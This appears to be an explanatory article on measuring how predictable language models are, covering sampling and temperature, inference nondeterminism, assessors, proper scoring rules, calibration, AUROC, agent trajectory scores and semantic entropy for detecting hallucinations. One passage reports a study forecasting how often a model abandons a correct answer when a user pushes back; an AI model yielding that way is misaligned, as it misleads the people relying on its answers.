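# Measuring How Predictable a Language Model's Behaviour Is

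## What is predicted, by whom, and from what information

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a passage of text, called the prompt, and continues it one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to search the web, edit files or operate other software. A model is predictable to the extent that someone can say in advance what it will do. A company may want to know which customer questions its chatbot will get wrong, and a safety tester may want to know how often a model will help with a dangerous request. A programmer who is an hour into an agent's run may want to know whether it will finish the job.

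A *predictor* forecasts the behaviour of a *target model*. The predictor can be a person, a statistical formula, a second language model, or the target model itself. Prediction is difficult even for a very good predictor because the target model does not always produce the same text from the same prompt.

### How a model produces text, and why it varies

Language models work in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is fixed and usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

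$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a positive number that controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, applies the formula to a customer-service agent that has received a refund request. To keep the arithmetic short, it treats four possible actions as single tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

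| Action | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask a question | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Every column is computed from the same four scores. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely token, and a high one spreads it more evenly across the tokens. Entropy is the standard measure of that spread.

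A separate piece of software, the decoder, then picks a token. When it samples, it lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draws a pseudo-random number, and takes the token whose stretch contains that number. With a draw of 0.7, the agent escalates the case at temperature 1, because that action occupies 0.637 to 0.839. At temperature 0.5, the same draw makes the agent look up the order. Some decoders discard unlikely tokens before drawing, keeping either a fixed number of the most probable ones (top-k) or the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a chosen total (top-p).

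The chosen token is added to the prompt and the model scores the whole vocabulary again, so one different token near the start can change the rest of the text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ continuations of only twenty tokens. In an agent, a different token can also change which actions it takes. An agent that escalates the case does not receive the order record, so everything it does afterwards starts from different information.

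Repeated runs can still differ when the temperature is set to zero, even though most software then takes the top-scoring token every time (greedy decoding) and makes no random draw. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a score. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and that the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users cannot see, so the variation looks random to them. These small differences usually don't change which token scores highest, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this numerical noise has a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one on those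 between 0.2 and 0.8. Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer are especially exposed, because a changed token early on can lead to a different chain and sometimes to a different answer, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* documents.

Users can no longer set the temperature on the newest commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that developers who run GPT-6 models with reasoning on must omit the temperature and top-p settings and cannot get token probabilities. Reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of these models, so an outsider who wants to know how likely it is to give a certain answer has to ask the same question many times and count how often that answer appears. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also requires users of Claude Fable 5.2 to omit the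 sampling settings.

### Five things to predict

How predictable a model is depends heavily on what is being forecast. Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights (the numbers that training fixes) anyone can download. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. Someone forecasting the *exact text* could do no better than to name that one, and would be right in under 8% of runs.

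All 1,000 texts agree for their first 102 tokens, which include the physicist's date of birth. They diverge at the birthplace, where 992 continue with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The *choice made* between those phrases is easy to predict, since a predictor that always picks Queens is right 99.2% of the time. Whether the model gets the birthplace *correct* is even easier to predict, because Queens is part of New York City and both phrases are true. The model's answer on this point of fact is therefore close to certain, even though predicting its full text word for word from the same prompt is close to hopeless.

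A predictor can also forecast *how often a behaviour occurs* across many prompts. Suppose someone asks the model about a thousand scientists. A predictor might correctly forecast that 3% of the answers will give a wrong year of birth without being able to identify any of those answers in advance. Developers often need this kind of number before a release, when they cannot yet know which prompts the public will send.

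The remaining target is *whether one particular run succeeds*, which matters most for agents. For example, an agent might have to write a page on Feynman with a source for every claim, and succeed in seven attempts out of ten. Anyone who knows this record can predict a 0.7 probability of success before each attempt. Distinguishing the three failures from the seven successes requires information that differs between attempts, such as a log entry showing that the agent opened an article about Feynman's sister Joan, who was also a physicist.

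The text is not always the hardest target to predict, even though a perfect forecast of it would also settle the choice and the correctness. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the counterexample of a classifier that assigns every input the same label. Its output is trivial to predict, but predicting where that output is wrong requires knowing the right label for each input, which means solving the classification problem itself. The paper also describes the reverse case, a model that writes marketing speeches. Its customers want surprising wording, but they need to know in advance whether the speech will follow the outline and avoid giving offence. The paper uses the term *validity indicators* for measurable outcomes of using a system, such as correctness and safety, as opposed to the output itself.

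### Chance and missing information

Suppose a model solves 60 out of 100 multiplication problems. A predictor given only this total can do no better than assign each problem a 0.6 chance of being solved. Suppose every problem is then run twenty times. If the model solves the same 60 each time, and the 40 it fails are the ones with factors of more than four digits, a predictor that is also given the problems can be right about all 100. If the model instead solves each problem in about twelve of its twenty runs, seeing the problems doesn't help, and 0.6 is still the best forecast, even though it can't identify which runs will fail.

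Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if it can be removed and aleatoric if it can't. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a biased coin that comes up heads with probability 0.7. Even a predictor that knows the bias exactly and has unlimited computing power will mispredict some of the tosses. Real models always succeed on some prompts, always fail on others, and give results that change from run to run on the rest. Running each prompt several times is the simplest way to find out how many fall into each group.

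How much of the error is irreducible depends on what the predictor is allowed to know. A pseudo-random number generator is a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called a seed. Anyone who knows the seed and the generator's state can work out every draw, but to anyone else the draws look random. Server load also looks random to a predictor without access to it, and it can change a model's output by changing the batch and therefore the order of additions. When Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic so that this order no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical, though the rewritten version ran more slowly. Agents also vary for outside reasons that no seed controls, such as a web page that has changed since the last run or a database that fails to respond. Error is therefore irreducible only relative to the information a predictor has. A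 predictor may also be too crude to find a pattern in that information, and a better predictor could remove the resulting error.

### What a predictor may have to go on

Predictors differ most in the information available to them. A predictor of a single answer normally has at least *the prompt*. People who use chatbots a lot constantly make predictions from the prompt, for instance when they decide not to ask something because they expect a poor answer.

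*Past results* add a record of how the target model did on earlier test items. The simplest statistic from this record is the *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurs overall. It gives a baseline for judging other predictors, and that baseline can be high. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly, a predictor that always says "correct" is right 95% of the time without using any information about the individual question. Researchers can also use the record to train an *assessor*, a predictor that estimates the chance that the target model will succeed on a new item, without seeing its answer. Each training example pairs the features of an item with whether the model succeeded on it. Because the assessor works before the target model runs, its user can send a question elsewhere instead of paying for an answer that is likely to be wrong.

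Past results have two weaknesses as a basis for prediction. First, an assessor may learn a pattern that holds only in its training data, for example that the model tends to fail questions in a certain format. Researchers therefore test assessors on *out-of-distribution* items, which come from tasks or benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that the assessor was not trained on. Second, providers may release a new version under the same model name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, and the past results then describe a model that is no longer in use.

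*Other models' results* can substitute for the target's own when there are few of those. If several stronger models have failed on a question, a weaker one will probably fail too. Results from many models also allow forecasts about an untested model, if it resembles the tested ones in known respects such as size.

*Samples* are answers that the target model has already given to the same prompt. With enough of them, a predictor can estimate how often each answer comes up, but each sample requires a full run, which for an agent may take hours. Asking a model to estimate its own chance of success also requires running it. A predictor may even be given the answer it has to judge, as a content filter is when it checks a reply before the user gets it. That makes the job easier, particularly for safety, but by then the target model has done the work, and an agent may already have acted.

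*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A predictor can use them as soon as the model has read the prompt, before it produces its first token. Normally, only someone who runs the model on their own machines can access them, which in practice means its developer or, if the weights are downloadable, anyone with the hardware.

A predictor has the most information when it has *a copy of the model*. Hydari and Iqbal show why a copy can be a perfect predictor. If two copies have the same weights, context, decoder and random state, and the arithmetic runs identically, they compute the same probabilities, receive the same random draw and pick the same token. That token is added to both contexts, so they remain identical, and the process repeats until the text ends. Philosophers sometimes imagine this kind of predictor in Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment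 in which someone makes a choice that another party has already predicted.

A copy with its own random draws is a much weaker predictor. In the refund example at temperature 1, the copy and the original would take the same action only about 47% of the time, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the actions. A predictor with no copy that knew only that looking up the order was the most likely action, and always predicted it, would be right about 64% of the time. Someone with a copy but not the seed would therefore do better to run the copy many times and predict the most common result.

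## How to score a forecast of what a model will do

If a predictor names the target model's most likely choice, researchers can count how often it is right. Most predictors instead give a probability, such as a 0.8 chance that the model will answer a question correctly. One answer can't show whether 0.8 was a good forecast, because the answer is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore combine many forecasts and their outcomes into a single score. There are several ways to do this, and which of two predictors scores better can depend on the method.

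Suppose two assessors, A and B, forecast whether a target model will answer each of ten questions correctly. The model then gets the first six right and the last four wrong.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Assessor A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
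| Assessor B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The simplest score is accuracy. If any forecast above 0.5 counts as a prediction that the model will be right, A is correct about seven questions and B about eight. But B would have had the same accuracy with forecasts of 0.51 and 0.49, because accuracy doesn't measure how far a forecast is from 0.5.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

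Weather forecasters met this problem long before AI researchers did. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring systems tempted forecasters to hedge, forecasting something other than what they expected because it would earn a better mark. Brier's remedy was to average the squared errors:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - y_i)^2$$

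Here $f_i$ is the forecast probability of success on question $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the model succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower is better. A scores 0.200 and B scores 0.192, so B is still slightly ahead. (Brier's original formula adds the squared error for "no rain" to the one for "rain". It runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the modern figure, which matters when comparing numbers from different papers.)

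The logarithmic score, or log score, depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{log score} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \ln f_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-f_i)\big]$$

Lower is again better in this form, but the order reverses, with A scoring 0.587 and B 0.799. B's two mistakes, on questions 6 and 8, each add 3.91 to its total before averaging and make up nearly all of it. A single mistake can add at most 1 under the Brier score, but the log score has no such limit, so a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 that turns out wrong makes the whole average infinite. Someone who knew only the model's overall success rate and forecast 0.6 for every question would get a log score of 0.673, which is better than B's.

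Both scores are *proper*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. They are also *strictly* proper, because no other report does as well. To see this for the Brier score, suppose the forecaster believes the chance of success is $p$ but reports $q$. Its expected squared error is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when $q = p$. For the log score, the expected loss is $-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$, and its derivative with respect to $q$ is

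$$\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}.$$

This is negative when $q < p$ and positive when $q > p$, so the loss has a single minimum at $q = p$.

Absolute error, the average of $|f_i - y_i|$, fails the test. The expected error is $p(1-q) + (1-p)q = p + (1-2p)q$, which is a straight line in $q$, so it is lowest at $q = 0$ or $q = 1$. A forecaster that believes the probability is 0.6 expects an error of 0.48 if it reports 0.6 but only 0.40 if it reports 1. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, includes this result as an exercise. In the example, A could cut its absolute error from 0.40 to 0.30 by rounding every 0.8 up to 1 and every 0.4 down to 0, but this would worsen its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.30 and make its log score infinite.

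Accuracy has a milder flaw. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) classifies it as proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report gets the best expected score but so does every other report on the same side of 0.5. Propriety matters for software assessors because developers train them by adjusting them until some score stops improving. An assessor trained on absolute error will drift towards 0 and 1 whatever the true probabilities are.

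Propriety still doesn't settle which score to use, because two strictly proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently (Du, 2020, *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*), as they did with A and B. The rankings can differ because each score gives different weights to the probability thresholds at which users act. For example, if accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad for a user as checking a right one, that user should accept answers only when the probability of success is above 0.9. Users who weigh these mistakes differently need other thresholds. Gneiting and Raftery review a theorem showing that every proper score for yes-or-no events amounts to a weighted average of the losses at all possible thresholds. The Brier score weights them equally, and the log score puts far more weight on those near 0 and 1. The log score therefore suits someone who will act only on near-certainty,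 such as a hospital that wants to use some of a model's answers unchecked.

### Calibration and resolution

The Brier score combines two different abilities, and the algebra that proved it proper also separates them. Group together all the forecasts with the same value. Say that group $k$ contains $n_k$ forecasts of $f_k$, and that the model succeeds on a share $o_k$ of those questions. The average squared error within the group is then $(f_k - o_k)^2 + o_k(1-o_k)$. Averaging over the groups, with $\bar{o}$ as the overall success rate, gives

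$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (f_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k n_k (o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The calibration term, which meteorologists call reliability, penalises probabilities that don't match the observed frequencies. Resolution measures how much the actual success rates differ between groups, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so no assessor can change it. Here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

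A's forecasts match the frequencies exactly. The model got four of A's five 0.8 questions right and two of its five 0.4 questions, so A's score is 0 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.200. B's score is 0.034 − 0.082 + 0.240 = 0.192. B has about twice A's resolution but loses most of that advantage because its forecasts are too extreme. The model succeeded on five of the six questions B forecast at 0.98 and on one of the four B forecast at 0.02.

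That fault is easily repaired by replacing 0.98 with 5/6 and 0.02 with 1/4, which lowers B's Brier score from 0.192 to 0.158. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* uses this kind of repair to explain the terms. The calibration penalty is the improvement from recalibration (0.192 to 0.158), and resolution is the gap between the recalibrated forecasts and a constant forecast of the base rate (0.158 against 0.240). The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that a statistical correction can always fix calibration but cannot improve resolution. A developer would have to work out the correction on a separate set of answers, though, because adjusting B to the same ten outcomes used to score it guarantees a good result.

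Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that proper scores in general, not just squared error, divide into calibration and resolution terms. However, the formula above is exact only when every forecast in a group is identical. Real assessors rarely give the same probability twice, so researchers usually sort forecasts into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and use each bin's average. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, prove that binning adds two terms for the variation inside the bins. In their test on 4,928 forecasts of sea temperature, leaving those terms out overstated the Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins.

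### Expected calibration error and AUROC

Many studies report calibration and discrimination separately. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between forecast and frequency, with each bin weighted by the share of forecasts in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\bar{f}_k - o_k\big|$$

Here $\bar{f}_k$ is the average forecast in bin $k$. With one bin for each distinct forecast, A's error is 0 and B's is 0.18. The error does not measure resolution, so a constant forecast of 0.6 also has an error of 0, although it is useless for telling one question from another.

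The calibration error also depends heavily on the bins. If all ten of B's forecasts go into one bin, their average is 0.596 against a success rate of 0.6, so the error drops from 0.18 to 0.004 because B's overconfidence in both directions cancels out. Small samples can instead exaggerate the error. If the model has a true 0.8 chance of success on each of five questions, it will get exactly four right only 41% of the time, so even a perfectly calibrated assessor will usually show some error on a test this short.

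*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. The curve plots the share of successes an assessor picks out against the share of failures it wrongly picks out, at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is how *STEP* (2026) defines AUROC. Ties count as half. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. A gets 17 points out of 24, an AUROC of 0.71, and B gets 19, an AUROC of 0.79.

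Any change that keeps the forecasts in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged. B would score 0.79 whether it forecast 0.98 and 0.02, 0.51 and 0.50, or 0.002 and 0.001. A user therefore can't learn from a high AUROC how often forecasts of 0.9 come true, or where to set the threshold for trusting an answer.

| | Better is | A | B | B, recalibrated | Always 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | higher | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
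| Brier score | lower | 0.200 | 0.192 | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Log score | lower | 0.587 | 0.799 | 0.495 | 0.673 |
| Calibration error | lower | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | higher | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

B scores better on accuracy, Brier score and AUROC, while A scores better on log score and calibration error. A is safer for a user who wants to act on the probabilities as given, because outcomes that B forecasts at 0.98 happen only 83% of the time. If a developer has enough past results to recalibrate the forecasts, B is the better starting point.

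AUROC is also a poor guide to how many alarms will be false when failures are rare. If 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, an assessor might flag 18 of them along with 98 of the 980 right answers. It would catch 90% of the wrong answers and flag only 10% of the right ones, but about five in six of its flags would be false alarms. *STEP* therefore adds the area under the precision-recall curve, since precision is the share of flags that are justified. With agents, a predictor can also get a high AUROC across many tasks just by identifying which tasks are hard. For this reason, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) also computes AUROC within each task.

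### Comparing assessors of different target models

A forecaster who always predicts a target model's overall success rate $c$ gets a Brier score of $c(1-c)$. This is 0.24 for a model that succeeds 60% of the time and 0.0475 for one that succeeds 95% of the time. Someone who knows nothing about the individual questions can therefore get a far better Brier score on the stronger model than A or B gets on the weaker one. Gneiting and Raftery warn more generally that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because otherwise they reflect both the forecaster's skill and how predictable the situations were.

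One fix is to report the improvement over the constant forecast as a fraction, $1 - \text{Brier}/c(1-c)$, which meteorologists call a skill score. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, but that for the Brier score the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

Winkler took a different route in *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994), which develops asymmetric scoring rules that are easier to compare across situations. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, apply the quadratic version to assessors. Each forecast gets

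$$W_i = \frac{(c-y_i)^2 - (f_i-y_i)^2}{D_i}, \qquad D_i = \begin{cases} c^2 & \text{if } f_i \le c \\ (1-c)^2 & \text{if } f_i > c \end{cases}$$

and the assessor's score is the average. The top line is the squared error of the constant forecast minus that of the assessor, and $D_i$ is the largest value the top line can take for a forecast on that side of $c$. Always forecasting $c$ therefore scores 0, perfect foresight scores 1, and anything worse than the constant forecast is negative. With $c = 0.6$, A scores 0.18 and B scores 0.20.

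The rule remains proper if the evaluator fixes $c$ in advance. A forecaster whose true belief is above $c$ expects a negative score from any forecast below $c$, since the constant forecast is closer to its belief. The divisor is the same for all forecasts above $c$, so the proof for the Brier score applies to them.

Winkler's score makes the two ends of the scale comparable, but some differences between target models remain. If a model has the same 0.6 chance of success on every question, no assessor can expect to score above 0. The score also becomes erratic for very accurate models. With $c = 0.95$, a forecast of 1 scores 1 if the model succeeds and −39 if it fails, so a few failures can determine the overall score.

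All these scores measure only the assessor's performance. A target model that always fails is perfectly predictable, so an assessor that always forecasts 0 would have a perfect Brier score of 0. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also use accuracy-rejection curves, which show how accurate the target model is on the questions that the assessor doesn't reject.

### Forecasts of how often something happens

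Forecasts of rates need other measures, because the outcome is a number between 0 and 1 rather than a success or a failure. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) includes forecasts of how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, with a separate rate for each school or university subject. It reports the *Pearson correlation* between forecast and measured rates, which shows whether the forecasts tend to be higher for subjects where the behaviour is more common. It also reports the *mean absolute error*, which is the average size of the error, and the *signed bias*, which is the average of forecast minus measurement. A negative bias means that the forecasts are too low on average.

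Suppose the measured rates for four subjects are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A predictor that forecasts 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% has a correlation of 1, a mean absolute error of 12.5 percentage points and a bias of −12.5. Another predictor forecasts 25% every time. It has a smaller mean absolute error of 10 points and zero bias, but it doesn't show which subjects have the highest rates. Correlation is undefined for a constant forecast, and Blandfort and Pawar count it as zero. A developer deciding where to add safeguards needs the first predictor, while one estimating how many users will be affected overall needs the second.

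Absolute error is a reasonable score for a rate measured over many answers, even though it is improper for single answers. Forecasters minimise their expected error by reporting the median of the outcomes they expect. If a single answer has a 0.6 chance of success, the median outcome is a success, so the best forecast is 1. For such a rate, the median is usually close to the mean, so forecasters have no similar incentive to report an extreme. Measured rates contain sampling error, so Blandfort and Pawar compare each correlation with a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could achieve.

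### Forecasts that change during a run

An agent's chance of success rises and falls as it works, and a predictor that watches the run can revise its forecast at every step. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define the correct forecast at step $t$ as the share of runs that would succeed if the agent continued many times from that exact point. Their *trajectory proper score* applies an ordinary proper score $S$ to each forecast $F_t$ and adds up the results:

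$$\text{TPS} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, S(F_t, Y), \qquad w_t = \frac{2(T-t+1)}{T(T+1)}$$

$Y$ is the final outcome, 1 or 0, and $T$ is the number of steps. The weights are the paper's default and count early steps most, because a warning is more useful when there is still time to act on it. An evaluator can use any other positive weights if they choose them beforehand. The score is strictly proper because the honest forecast is uniquely best at each step, so a positively weighted sum is best only when every forecast is honest.

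For a run of four steps, the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the forecast probabilities of success are 0.7, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 and the agent fails, the squared errors are 0.49, 0.64, 0.09 and 0.01, and the weighted loss is 0.407. Scoring only the last forecast would give a loss of 0.01, even though the predictor was confident of success for the first two steps.

Taking the Brier score of a run's average forecast is worse, because it can reward exaggeration. Suppose a predictor starts a two-step run at 0.5 and then, after good news, believes 0.9. An honest second forecast makes the average 0.7 and the expected squared error 0.13. Reporting 1 instead raises the average to 0.75 and lowers the expected error to 0.1125. Raghu and colleagues prove that using the lowest forecast of a run as the summary has the same fault.

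AUROC and a proper score can diverge widely in practice. On 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, the Gemma 4 31B model stated its confidence at each step, nearly always as 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Recalibrating those numbers changed AUROC by only 0.010, but it improved the logarithmic trajectory score by 5.67, from 5.66 below a constant forecast of the base rate to 0.008 above it. Recalibration corrected a large error in the scale of the confidences, but they still contained almost no information about which runs would succeed.

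Some runs have no outcome to score because the agent reaches its step limit first. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, 145 of the 308 runs in the main analysis ended this way, and they were three times as long as the completed ones. Leaving them out biases the test towards easy tasks. The exact solution weights the success and failure scores by the chance that the run would have succeeded if it had continued, but evaluators seldom know that chance. Raghu and colleagues use a simpler method, which counts every unfinished run as a failure. Including those runs raised the average score from −0.816 to −0.657 (higher is better in their notation), although the forecasts didn't change. Counting unfinished runs as failures also changes the best forecast to the probability that the agent will succeed within the step limit, which may be more useful to a user with a fixed budget.

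## Token entropy, semantic entropy and agreement between repeated answers

Even an ideal predictor makes mistakes if the target model gives different answers to the same prompt, so it helps to know how much the answers vary. The usual measure is entropy. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and so on, their entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. It is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, and then it equals the natural logarithm of their number. (Papers that use base-2 logarithms get figures 1.44 times as large.)

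### The entropy of a token and of a whole answer

*Token entropy* is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. In the refund example, the entropy over the four actions is 0.48 at temperature 0.5, 0.96 at temperature 1 and 1.24 at temperature 2. The maximum for four actions is ln 4, or 1.39. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely options that would have the same entropy, which is about 1.6, 2.6 and 3.4 at the three temperatures.

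For a whole answer, the outcomes are all the texts the model could write. The probability of an answer $s$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Nobody can list every possible answer, so researchers sample some and average $-\ln P(s \mid x)$. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out two problems with this estimate. Rare answers have very large values of $-\ln P$ and dominate the average, which makes it unreliable. Long answers also look more uncertain than short ones, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Many researchers therefore divide $\ln P$ by the number of tokens. This *length normalisation* assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is only sometimes true.

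Token entropy and whole-answer entropy both treat a choice of words as if it were a choice of content. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has been asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of these answers is 0.94. But two of them mean the same thing, and the entropy of the two meanings, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, is only 0.33. The gap has an exact interpretation:

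$$H(\text{wording}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{meaning})$$

The last term is the uncertainty about the wording that remains once the meaning is known, which is 0.62 here. It can't be negative, so the entropy of the exact answers is never lower than the entropy of their meanings. The full entropy of 0.94 matters to someone who has to predict the exact text, but about two thirds of it is irrelevant to someone who only needs to know which city the model will name.

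### Semantic entropy step by step

Kuhn and colleagues called the entropy of the meanings *semantic entropy* and gave a procedure for estimating it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues refined the procedure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

1. **Sample.** The target model answers the same question ten times at temperature 1. It also answers once at temperature 0.1, and the researchers mark this answer right or wrong.
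2. **Test for entailment.** One sentence entails another if the other must be true whenever it is. A second language model checks whether answer 1 entails answer 2 and whether answer 2 entails answer 1. It reads the question too, since "Paris" on its own isn't a statement and entails nothing.
3. **Cluster.** Two answers share a cluster only if each entails the other. An answer that matches no existing cluster starts a new one. Comparing each answer with one member of every cluster is enough, because sameness of meaning carries over from one answer to the next.
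4. **Add up probabilities.** The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of the sampled answers in its cluster, rescaled so that all clusters together add up to 1. If the model's token probabilities are unavailable, each cluster's share of the ten answers serves instead. Farquhar and colleagues call this the discrete version and found that it performs about as well.
5. **Compute the entropy** of the cluster probabilities.

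Outsiders need the discrete version for models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose token probabilities OpenAI does not release.

Suppose a model answers the question "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times.

| Answer | Times sampled | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra. | 3 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra. | 2 | Canberra |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | 2 | Canberra |
| Canberra is the capital. | 1 | Canberra |
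| Australia's capital is Canberra. | 1 | Canberra |
| Sydney. | 1 | Sydney |

The first word has five variants and an entropy of 1.47. The exact answers have an entropy of 1.70, out of a maximum of 2.30 for ten samples. But nine answers name Canberra and one names Sydney, so the semantic entropy is only 0.33.

Answers with almost the same wording can differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues mention a model that gives two different answers about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Suppose it replies "Sotorasib targets the KRAS G12C mutation" six times, which is correct, and "Sotorasib targets the KRAS G12D mutation" four times. Each wording has its own meaning, so the entropy is 0.67 whether one counts wordings or meanings. The model is much less predictable about Australia (1.70) than about the drug when judged by exact wording, but twice as uncertain about the drug when judged by meaning.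 Averaging over tokens hides almost all of this uncertainty. If the sentence has twelve tokens and only one varies, the average token entropy is 0.06, which wrongly suggests that the model is nearly certain.

### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

Both teams tested whether semantic entropy could separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Kuhn and colleagues used OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters on about 8,000 quiz questions from the TriviaQA dataset and 8,000 CoQA questions about supplied passages. With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the ten answers sampled for each question contained 3.89 different meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Counting meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.66 on CoQA. The best sampling temperature was 0.5. Lower temperatures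 produced too little variety, and higher ones made the answers less accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues used newer models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and full-sentence answers. They tried to detect *confabulations*, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The team withheld the source passages supplied with some questions because the models made too few mistakes when given these passages.

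Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person might differ only in whether they cover the family or the career first. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

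These results concern ranking only. An entropy of 0.33 is not a probability of error, so turning it into one requires past results.

### Estimating entropy from a few samples

Generating five to ten answers to each question takes five to ten times as much compute as generating one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoid this extra compute by training a probe to estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations. Other researchers try to learn more from each sample.

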